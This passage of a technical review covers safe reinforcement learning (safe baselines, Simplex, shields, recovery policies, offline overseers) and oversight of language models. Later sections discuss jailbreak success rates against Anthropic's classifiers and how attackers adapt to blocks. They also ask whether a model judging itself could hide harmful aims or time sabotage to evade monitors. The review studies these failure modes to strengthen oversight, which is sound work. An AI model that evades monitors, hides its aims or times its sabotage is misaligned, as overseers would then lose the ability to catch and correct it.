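H³/(τ − c⁰) × √(|S|³|A|K) + H⁵|S|³|A| / min((τ − c⁰)², τ − c⁰)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The first term grows with √K, which is sublinear, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The second term does not grow with K, apart from logarithms, and comes partly from the episodes spent on the baseline alone.

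### How slack pays for exploration

Suppose the limit is 10 and the baseline has an expected cost of 6, leaving a margin of 4. The learner has to run the baseline until the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below 8, so the total allowance for error must be less than 2. If the baseline's expected cost were 9, the threshold would be 9.5 and the allowance would have to be less than 0.5, a quarter as large. Since the allowance shrinks with 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, the learner would need 16 times as many visits.

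The margin also determines how often the learner may try a policy that it has not yet shown to be safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a rule from earlier work that chooses between the two policies at random before each episode. If the new policy's pessimistic cost w is above the limit, the learner runs the baseline with probability

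(w − τ)/(w − c⁰)

For a new policy with a pessimistic cost of 14, this is (14 − 10)/(14 − 6), or one half. The expected cost is then at most half of 6 plus half of 14, or 10.

| Baseline's expected cost | Margin | Baseline-only episodes under the rule of Liu and colleagues, relative to the first row | Share of episodes for a new policy with pessimistic cost 14, under the rule of Zuo and Stradi |
|---|---|---|---|
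| 6 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 16 | 20% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,600 | 2.4% |

With almost no margin, the learner spends nearly all its time repeating what it already knows. This slows its progress towards the better estimates it needs before it can explore more.

A drawback of the random choice is that only the mixture has to respect the limit. In an episode where the learner draws the new policy, the true expected cost may be 14. That is acceptable for energy use but harder to defend for collisions, since the people in the warehouse that day gain nothing from the robot's caution on other days.

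The formula for the allowance implies a very large number of baseline episodes. For a task with 20 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, a margin of 4, and a baseline that follows the same path every time, it implies more than 16 million episodes before the logarithmic factor and around 600 million with it. The proofs are useful for showing what a learner needs to know and how the number of baseline episodes rises as the margin shrinks, but a robotics company could not use them to plan a training schedule.

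### What later work improved

According to Yu and colleagues, the baseline is needed at the start because the learner has no information about its environment and so cannot establish that any other policy is safe. Their algorithm, DOPE+, also begins by running the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, until the pessimistic estimates leave at least one policy within the limit. The number of episodes required grows with 1/(τ − c⁰)².

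Their improvement comes from a smaller allowance for error. Earlier methods allowed for the possibility that a mistake about where an action leads could change the later cost by as much as H, the largest possible total. Yu and colleagues use the variance of the later cost, which is usually much smaller. This reduces the main regret term to H^2.5/(τ − c⁰) × √(|S|²|A|K), which is smaller than Liu and colleagues' by a factor of √(H|S|). An intermediate method called DOPE had already achieved part of that reduction. In a simulated task with three states, 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the limit. The newer methods reduce how much reward the learner gives up for safety, with the same safety guarantee.

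A poor baseline need not slow the learner permanently. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a safer baseline, using the random mixture to stay within the limit during the search. It stops searching once it finds a policy with at least half the largest possible margin. If d is the original margin and ρ the largest possible one, regret over T episodes is on the order of √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √T/d or worse for earlier methods. With an original margin of 0.1 and a largest possible margin of 4, the part of the regret that grows with T would be about 40 times smaller.

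Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm can avoid the remaining loss. They consider two environments that look alike at first but differ in which actions lead to the larger margin. A policy that is safe in both can take these actions with a probability of only about d/ρ, and each try yields information proportional to ρ². The learner therefore gains about dρ of information per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to find out which environment it is in. Until then, it must rely mostly on the baseline.

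### When nobody has a safe policy to hand

In their second case, Liu and colleagues allow some violation but bound the total. The learner aims for a stricter limit, τ − ε_k, where the extra caution ε_k shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. It also gives cost a weight, which rises after an episode whose estimated cost exceeds the stricter limit and falls after one whose estimated cost stays below it. The learner then picks the policy with the highest reward minus weighted cost. The main regret term is the same as before, and the bound on total violation does not depend on K.

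A bounded total violation can still be very large. Most violations come at the start, when the learner has learned least and ε_k may be so large that no policy could meet the stricter limit. The proof can rely on a feasible policy only once ε_k has fallen to half the margin, which takes more than 30 billion episodes in the 20-state task with a margin of 4. The bound also uses the looser measure of violation, in which later caution can offset earlier violations.

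*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) removes that second weakness. It also uses a safety margin that shrinks over time, but it counts every excess, and the total excess grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes, T. In exchange, regret may grow as T^(5/6) instead of √T. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 compared with 1,000.

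Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add an intermediate case, where the learner has a safe policy but does not know its cost. The learner can still achieve zero violation by estimating the cost conservatively. They also state that the existence of a safe policy does not protect anyone until the learner finds it. A policy that already works, even a slow one, is therefore far more useful in the early period than a proof that a good one exists.

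### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have long used a more direct method, letting a simple controller take over from a complex one. The Simplex architecture was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to systems made of many parts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A second controller keeps the machine stable and safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the safe controller if the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger.

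Engineers verify the safe controller and the decision module in advance, but not the complex controller. The design therefore suits neural networks, which are hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. The complex controller may have to deliver a parcel, while the safe one only has to land the drone. The learned controller keeps its full capability, but the checks determine whether it controls the machine.

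*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The complex controller in such a design can also be a human pilot.

It is not always possible to verify the safe controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces advance verification with checks while the system runs, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In simulations, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

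A learner also needs a way to get control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the safe controller keeps control permanently after the first switch. A system still in training would then stop learning the first time it got into danger. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the neural network once it is safe, and retrain the network during operation so that the safe controller has to take over less often. They tested this on systems including a ground rover among obstacles and a controller for an artificial pancreas.

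### Shields built from a specification

A shield removes individual unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield before training from a specification and an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level never falls below 1 litre" or "an open valve stays open for three seconds". The abstraction is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action.

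A program combines the two into a game between the agent and its environment, then finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does within the abstraction. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. It can act before the agent chooses, by listing the safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice.

In one example, a shield controls the inlet valve of a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close again. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres.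 A simple alarm at 99 litres would come too late. Planning ahead is the shield's main advantage over a blocker that checks only the last action before an accident.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second. The shielded agents respected their specifications and did at least as well as unshielded ones in the tank, two small grid worlds, a driving simulation and the Atari game Seaquest. In the driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

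These agents needed no examples of failure, because people supplied an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this model the main downside of shielding. The guarantee also lapses if the real environment behaves in a way the abstraction rules out. For example, if a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank. A shield is therefore a poor choice for a robot that has to recognise an unstable stack from a camera image, though it works well for a tank.

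A shield that corrects actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions even if it was penalized for them. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop proposing them, since the shield replaces each one with a safe action.

### Recovery RL

Recovery RL handles tasks that nobody can specify so neatly. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use two learned policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy tries only to reduce danger. A safety critic decides between them, using an estimate that satisfies

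Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount that gives later violations less weight. If the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the system executes the recovery policy's action instead.

The researchers first trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, they collected these by starting the agent in various places and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They trained the task policy as though its own proposed action had produced whatever happened next, even when the recovery policy had acted. Without this relabelling, the task policy didn't learn which of its proposals led to a takeover, and it rarely completed the task.

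Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety, measuring successes per violation. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. On a surgical research robot that had to avoid 3D-printed obstacles, it did about three times better, though with only three runs per method. All the methods that used a safety critic trained it on the same recorded violations, so the gain probably comes from using separate policies for reward and safety.

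Some violations remained despite the high ratio. In a task of lifting one block without toppling others, performance dropped sharply without the initial training on recorded violations, but much less when the critic and recovery policy did not keep learning during the task. Most of the protection therefore came from what the system had learned before it started acting.

### Switching between exploration and safety

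In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) aimed to avoid all mistakes. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, where they could start it in any situation. They then froze it and trained a second policy to reach goals, with the safety policy ready to take over. This relies on balance working the same way everywhere, as it does for a hiker who can use the same skill to avoid falling on a new path.

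Tests of the method used a simulated drone and a cart that balances a pole. A mistake meant the pole or drone tilted too far, or the cart or drone left its permitted area. In both tasks, random actions cause mistakes, and so does doing almost nothing.

The switch uses an estimate of how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. If the state is too close to failure, the system treats the risk as the maximum. On the cart, the safety policy took over when the estimate rose above 70 steps. The exploring policy regained control once the estimate for its own proposed action fell below 30. The researchers also tried equal thresholds:

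| Take over above | Hand back below | Mistakes on the cart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | 0 to 27 per run | About 70% |
| 70 steps | 70 steps | Far more | More than with 70 and 30 |

Each run lasted 500,000 steps, so even the worst run with thresholds of 70 and 30 had only about one mistake in 18,500 steps. A standard method with no protection reached about 98% of the goals but made far more mistakes. The protected runs reached fewer goals partly because some goals lay close to the edge of the track, where the safety policy kept the cart from going.

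The drone made at most 7 mistakes in a million steps and reached almost as many goals as the unprotected method, with more variation between runs. Its best thresholds were different. Among the tested combinations of 10 and 20 steps, equal values were safest, while a gap between them made the drone less stable. Developers therefore cannot copy thresholds from one machine to another, and finding them by trial on a real machine would cause some of the accidents the switch is meant to prevent.

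### When the switch depends on a learned critic

Recovery RL and the 2025 method both use a learned overseer to decide when the fallback should act, so they still depend on a component that may not yet be reliable. Simplex and shielding avoid this problem by using verified rules, but they work only where engineers can write such rules.

In the 2025 study, with thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake on the cart occurred while the safety policy was already in control. The system had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the copies of the critic disagreed strongly shortly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in that situation. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on how the safety policy had been trained. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run. Pecqueux-Guézénec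 and colleagues suggest adding the critics' disagreement to the switching rule and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

Thananjeyan and colleagues similarly found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. They find this encouraging because the system could call a human supervisor at that point. That would help if the robot is slow enough for the person to act. For a falling pole or a tipping drone, the call would probably come too late, and the better remedy is to switch to the recovery policy earlier and accept slower learning.

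### Where the safe policy comes from

The theorems assume a safe policy, which someone has to supply. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller that puts avoiding collisions first and keeps to strict speed limits. A mentor can serve as the safe policy for an agent that asks for help, as can an older language model for a newer one. These are all plausible choices, but their safety is measured under certain conditions, so a controller that was safe in one warehouse may not be safe in one with narrower aisles.

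The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the baseline's cost. In the earlier example, the learner ran a baseline with a cost of 6 half the time and a new policy with a cost of up to 14 the other half. If the baseline really costs 7, the average cost can reach 10.5, above the limit. A cautious upper estimate of the baseline's cost guards against this, but it reduces the margin and slows learning.

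### When no action is safe

A fallback works only while the system can still reach safety. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge because past a certain point every available action leads over it. The cart and the drone can also reach such states, so the fallback has to take over before they do. Some methods avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can stop at any moment. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm but not for a drone, which falls if its motors stop.

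In some tasks, no policy stays within the limit. A robot that carries loads through a crowded aisle may be unable to meet a strict collision limit at any useful speed. No baseline then has a positive margin, the zero-violation results do not apply, and a shield cannot find a safe first action. The designer has to change the task, for example by clearing people from the aisle, or leave the robot switched off.

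## Training the overseer before the system runs

A fallback protects people while the overseer learns, but the overseer can also do much of its learning before the guarded system starts running, which is called a warm start. In Recovery RL, most of the protection came from training on recorded violations in advance. The developer needs examples of danger from outside the job itself. These can come from practice in a setting where failure does little harm, from old records, from written rules that a language model expands into examples, or from what a capable model has already learned.

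### Practice where failure is cheap

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic on an easy task where the robot may fail, then use it to guard the robot as it learns a harder task. In the first phase, which they call pre-training, the robot's only guard is the critic that is still being trained, so the developer has to choose a setting where failures do little harm.

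People supply only a signal that marks failure, such as a robot falling or a robot hand dropping its object, and don't have to describe the movements that lead up to it. The robot could practice in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by, though all the experiments used simulation.

Practice produces a policy and a critic. The critic estimates the risk of later failure, as the critic in Recovery RL does. On the new task, the system draws several possible actions from the policy, discards those whose risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If every action is too risky, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments this usually steadied the robot, but the robot then earned little reward for the rest of the attempt.

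The risk of an action depends on what the robot does next, so the critic's estimates depend on which practice runs it learns from. If an untrained robot takes a careful step and then moves randomly, it soon falls, and the critic learns to treat the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on recent runs in which its filter was already blocking actions. They also favoured actions just below the threshold, which are the most informative about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

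Early in training, the critic rated most actions as likely to fail, so the filter rejected most of the safe ones, including those that would have led to higher reward. To work around this, the researchers calculated the critic's training targets as if the robot's next action came from the unfiltered policy. Such errors wasted only time during practice, but on the job the robot would hardly move, and its operator would be strongly tempted to switch the overseer off.

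In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the guarded agent fell about 1% of the time while it learned. A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 steps and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. A simulated hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it 50% further. The guarded learner dropped the cube less often than any other method, though the unguarded learner performed the task better. All the methods had the same practice, so the critic probably accounts for the difference.

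A fall rate of 5% is still high for a real machine. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so the 500,000 steps of learning include at least 1,000 attempts and, at that rate, at least 50 falls.

The paper proves that every policy the robot tries on the new task will stay below the risk threshold. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, that practice covered every state and action the robot meets later, and that a safe action always exists. Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. The coverage assumption is the hardest to satisfy, since a robot that has practised only at low speed has probably never been in some of the positions it would reach at higher speed.

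The critic also gave little weight to distant failures. For the walking robot, each extra step before a failure multiplied the failure's weight by 0.7, and the threshold was 0.1. An action certain to cause a fall seven steps later would therefore score 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and pass. Developers have to choose both numbers during practice, because testing different values on the real task would be unsafe.

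### Records with few accidents

A developer who already has records of a machine at work can use offline safe reinforcement learning to train an overseer without new trials. The records are a fixed set of steps, each with a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. The method can produce either a safe policy or an overseer for a policy that someone else has trained.

Careful operators leave few violations in their records, and a human guard's interventions leave even fewer. If a person stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the last recorded state is labeled "safe", although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the wall. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe but infeasible. A method that treats every recorded state as equally safe will learn to enter these states.

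Xue and colleagues removed every violation from the records of 17 simulated tasks and trained several existing methods on what was left. A policy trained to imitate the violation-free records exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks, averaging 4.4 times the limit.

Their own method, PROCO, fills the gap with a written rule and a learned simulator. Given a description of the task and the safety limit, a language model writes a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The researchers instruct it to make the rule stricter than the real limit, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe. They then test the program on up to 100 real violations, all of which it should flag, and on the safe records, of which it may flag only a certain share. If the program fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.

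PROCO also learns from the records to predict how each action changes the state. It starts from recorded states, simulates a few steps with some random variation, and keeps the runs that reach an unsafe state. These runs help it identify the recorded states from which an unsafe state could no longer be avoided. When several versions of the simulator predict different outcomes, it uses the worst outcome.

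PROCO can be added to other offline methods, and Xue and colleagues tried it with three:

| Base method | Tasks within the limit, without and with PROCO | Average cost (limit = 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 and 15 of 17 | 10.70 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 and 12 of 17 | 4.96 and 0.69 | 0.38 and 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 and 8 of 17 | 6.99 and 1.44 | 0.38 and 0.19 |

Safety improved greatly, but with FISOR the reward fell by more than 70%, so much of the safety may come from policies that attempt very little. That can be acceptable early on, when a robot's safety matters more than its speed, but it is less attractive as a permanent arrangement.

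PROCO fails when its rule or its simulator is wrong. Safety was poor when the researchers skipped the checks on the program or did not ask for a stricter rule. One of the three language models also produced less safe policies than the others. Longer simulations made the navigation tasks less safe, because the simulator's errors build up with each step. PROCO is most useful when the data contain few violations. When FISOR had all the recorded violations, adding PROCO made it safer but lowered its reward.

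### Certifying another policy's actions

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) train an overseer that checks a separate policy. Their method, MoViL, starts with the set of all states that are not violations. It then repeatedly removes the states from which the recorded actions almost never lead to another state in the set. The first round removes states one step from an almost certain violation, the second removes those two steps away, and so on. This is close to how Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields, except that MoViL works from records and needs no written model of the environment.

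A later round can remove a dangerous state that an earlier round kept, but no round can restore a safe state once it has been removed, and its absence can cause the removal of others. The method therefore keeps any state that was followed by a long enough run of safe steps in the records. Without this protection, the average cost rose and the reward fell.

Wang and Zhang first tested MoViL on a simulated car steering round an obstacle, where they could calculate independently which states were safe. After training on 200,000 recorded steps, MoViL misclassified 0.42% of the dangerous states as safe and 0.62% of the safe states as dangerous. (The paper treats "safe" as the positive class, so its false positives are what we call misses here.) FISOR, trained on the same records, missed no dangerous states but misclassified 5.52% of the safe ones as dangerous.

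The main tests used a policy trained to imitate the best low-cost records, with MoViL checking each action. Two networks score the action, and it passes only if both scores are at least 0.99. Otherwise the system compares ten candidates, including the original action, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The combined system stayed within the cost limit on all 17 robot and driving tasks, with average costs of 3% to 4% of the limit. On the eight robot tasks, the imitation policy alone averaged close to the limit.

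These records included violations, so the result does not solve the problem that Xue and colleagues studied. The policy also imitated the same records that trained its overseer, so its proposals would seldom have been unfamiliar to the overseer. A policy that explores would be a harder test. The fallback also leaves a gap, because it chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which may still fail the safety check.

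### From written rules to a classifier

Waiting for recorded violations makes no sense when the danger is a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) instead start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

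A language model uses the rules to write many examples of permitted and forbidden content. The developers add variations and a stock of harmless text, then train a classifier on the labelled results. The classifier can check a request before the model answers and check the answer as the model writes it. The developers can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating new examples, without waiting for a real case. Sangfor's retraining process, by contrast, needed at least 30 examples of a new threat to start.

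Jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to give answers its developer meant to prevent. The first generation reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in an area.

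Rules and synthetic examples cover only what their writers thought of. Further testing found two kinds of attack that the first generation of classifiers tended to miss, partly because it judged requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. To save computing, a probe on the guarded model's internal activity first screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score combines the scores from both.

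Red-teamers, people who try to break a system in order to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with a last-generation system that they tested in the same way:

| | Last generation | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk weaknesses found | 13 | 1 |
| Computing cost, relative to last generation | 100% | 3.5% |
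| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight against the final version.

The difference in robustness is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the number of hours suggests. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 weaknesses, and the chance of finding one or none by luck alone is roughly 12%. The results also depend on who does the testing. For an intermediate version of the system, the paid red-teaming programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

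The refusal rate on real traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop Anthropic gives as 87%. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers judged real conversations but could not block them. The 0.38% comes from the earlier paper. In the new paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the final version improves on it by about a third. Most of the larger drop therefore probably comes from differences in training, thresholds or traffic rather than from the new design. At any of these rates, most users would rarely notice the classifier.

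### What a capable model already knows

A capable language model can recognise many kinds of harm without a training set for each one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this ability. After each answer from Claude, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

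Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read it all again. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing costs, and users do not see the assessments.

For the warm start, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was given the full safety rules and wrote sample assessments, and Anthropic trained Claude to produce similar ones. This step trained Claude to write only the assessment, not the conversation before it, so Claude learned to judge harmful content without learning to produce it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that had the right format, identified the harm correctly and gave a priority close to the stronger model's.

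On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both models missed. Since Claude learned its assessments from a stronger model, the two may well miss some of the same conversations.

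The method depends heavily on the model's ability. 凤凰网 reports a comparison of four model sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. The larger models seem to apply a general understanding of harm. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the catch rate for the missing category barely fell. Self-assessment is therefore promising for new kinds of misuse, which a classifier trained on fixed categories can miss, but it offers little help to a developer who has only a small model.

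A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. The production classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged only about 500 conversations per million in total.

Self-assessment also performed poorly when used to block messages in real time, reducing attackers' success only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which message triggered a block, so they can keep adjusting until something passes. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, groups the flags by customer each night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team.

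Self-assessment does not stop the first harmful answer, so people still need another guard for that. It can shorten the time before anyone notices a new threat, a delay that the retraining times at Sangfor did not include. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

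### The guarded model as its own judge

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model both gives the answer and judges it. A prompt that gets the model to cooperate may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. A small separate classifier captures less of the context, but a prompt that works on the main model does not necessarily work on the classifier. O'Shei expects operators to keep self-assessment for subtle cases and add fixed controls that the model cannot bypass by argument.

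The objection is strongest for conversations in which the model has already complied. An overall catch rate doesn't test it, because it includes conversations where the model refused and presumably recognised the harm. A better test would measure the catch rate only where the model gave a harmful answer, and compare it with a separate classifier's rate. The weak results in live blocking are consistent with O'Shei's concern, though attackers can also learn to evade a separate classifier by watching what it blocks.

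Some evidence suggests that a judge can share the guarded model's internals and still improve detection. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that reads the guarded model's own activity. Its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and an external classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Using a probe is different from asking the model for its opinion, but these results support using an inside judge alongside an outside one.

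Self-assessment is used to detect misuse by people, and a model usually has no reason to protect a scammer. Self-assessment is much weaker evidence about whether the model has harmful aims of its own, because a model that hides such aims in its answers could also hide them in its self-assessment.

### How many labelled examples an overseer needs

*Theoretical predictions on the sample efficiency of training policies and activation monitors*, a post on using training to remove deliberate bad behaviour, gives a rough guide to how much data is enough. It compares training the policy not to misbehave with training an activation monitor, such as a probe, to reject the policy's bad actions.

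The post begins with VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A classifier that blocks everything above a cut-off on a single scale has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give one example either label but can never block the lower of two examples and allow the higher. A linear probe that takes thousands of numbers as input has a VC dimension in the thousands.

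If the labels are correct and the family of classifiers contains a perfect one, the error can in theory fall roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the family's VC dimension and n is the number of labelled examples. With noisy labels, the avoidable part of the error falls more slowly, in proportion to √(d/n). In the post's test on a simple linear boundary, ordinary gradient-based training also followed the slower pattern, even without noise. The post therefore assumes by default that error falls as 1/√n for both policies and monitors.

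The difference is large when the target is strict. Suppose 100 examples give an error of 10%:

| Target error | Examples if error falls with 1/n | Examples if error falls with 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Few organisations could collect a million real examples of serious misuse, which is a good reason to use synthetic ones. Training takes far fewer examples if a clear gap separates good actions from bad ones. A linear classifier can then reach zero error after a number of examples that depends on the width of the gap, not on the VC dimension.

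As training makes a policy behave better, the policy produces fewer examples of bad behaviour to learn from. A more careful agent slowed the training of the Blocker in the same way. If the policy's rate of bad actions is 1/√n after n such examples, it produces only about (1.5T)^(2/3) of them in T steps. Over a million steps that is about 13,000 examples, and the policy still misbehaves on 0.9% of steps. If every step had produced an example, the rate would have fallen to 0.1%. A developer who trains only the monitor and leaves the policy unchanged keeps a steady supply of examples, but then relies on the monitor to catch every bad action.

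The post also favours monitors because a monitor has a narrower job than a policy and produces only a single judgement, not a long series of actions. Using both could be better still. If the policy attempts a bad action 1% of the time and the monitor misses 1% of those, only one action in 10,000 is both bad and allowed. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which the post calls dubious.

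These predictions assume that the system will misbehave many times before it causes an unacceptable outcome, since otherwise there is no time to collect examples. They also assume that someone can label the bad actions fairly well, although deliberate sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake. The basic result requires later cases to resemble the training examples. The post also uses a second result that allows the cases to change, but that result applies to a simpler class of mathematical problems than neural networks. Even a low average error may give little protection if the model can time its sabotage to do the most damage.

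Real systems may need fewer examples than the theory suggests. According to the post, a capable model already knows how to avoid sabotage, so training only has to bring out that knowledge. There is also some encouraging evidence for monitors. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using only a few examples of the behaviour. When these examples were scarce, adding many ordinary ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. A developer with five recorded incidents and thousands of harmless cases should therefore probably use all of them.

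More data also stops helping at some point. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available conversations, and using more did not improve it. On three tasks, Wang and Zhang got similar results whether they trained their overseer on a quarter of the records or all of them. In both cases the extra examples came from the same source as the first ones. A developer whose overseer has stopped improving should probably look for a different source of examples before generating more from the same one.

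## Overestimating danger while the overseer is uncertain

An overseer trained in advance will still encounter actions that its data barely cover, and it can then greatly overestimate or underestimate their risk. An overestimate prevents some useful work, but an underestimate can get somebody hurt, so a common response is to make the overseer pessimistic where data are thin. It uses the highest risk that the data still make plausible, and this estimate falls as data accumulate.

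Suppose the warehouse robot has made a sharp turn 10 times without toppling a stack. The true risk could be close to zero, but it could also be 26%, because a turn that dangerous would still go well 10 times in a row about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the upper estimate falls to 3% after 100 safe turns and 0.3% after 1,000. If the limit is 5%, a pessimistic overseer would block the turn until it had a record of 59 safe turns. The main drawback of pessimism is that the overseer can't collect those records while it blocks the turn.

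The pessimism usually applies only to cost. The learner in *Safety by Design* (2026), like that of Liu and colleagues, is optimistic about reward. (For a reward model, pessimism means lowering the score instead.)

Liu and colleagues can calculate an upper estimate directly because their learner counts its visits to each state. A critic that judges camera images almost never sees the same state twice, so it needs another way to identify which states it has little data on.

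### A critic trained to overestimate

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the pessimism into the critic's training. Their method needs no safe baseline and no written model of the environment, only a signal that is 1 when a catastrophic failure happens and 0 otherwise. The critic, Q_C(s, a), estimates the probability of a later failure. Each round of training makes the following total as small as possible:

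α × (E_records[Q_C(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ × E_records[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²]

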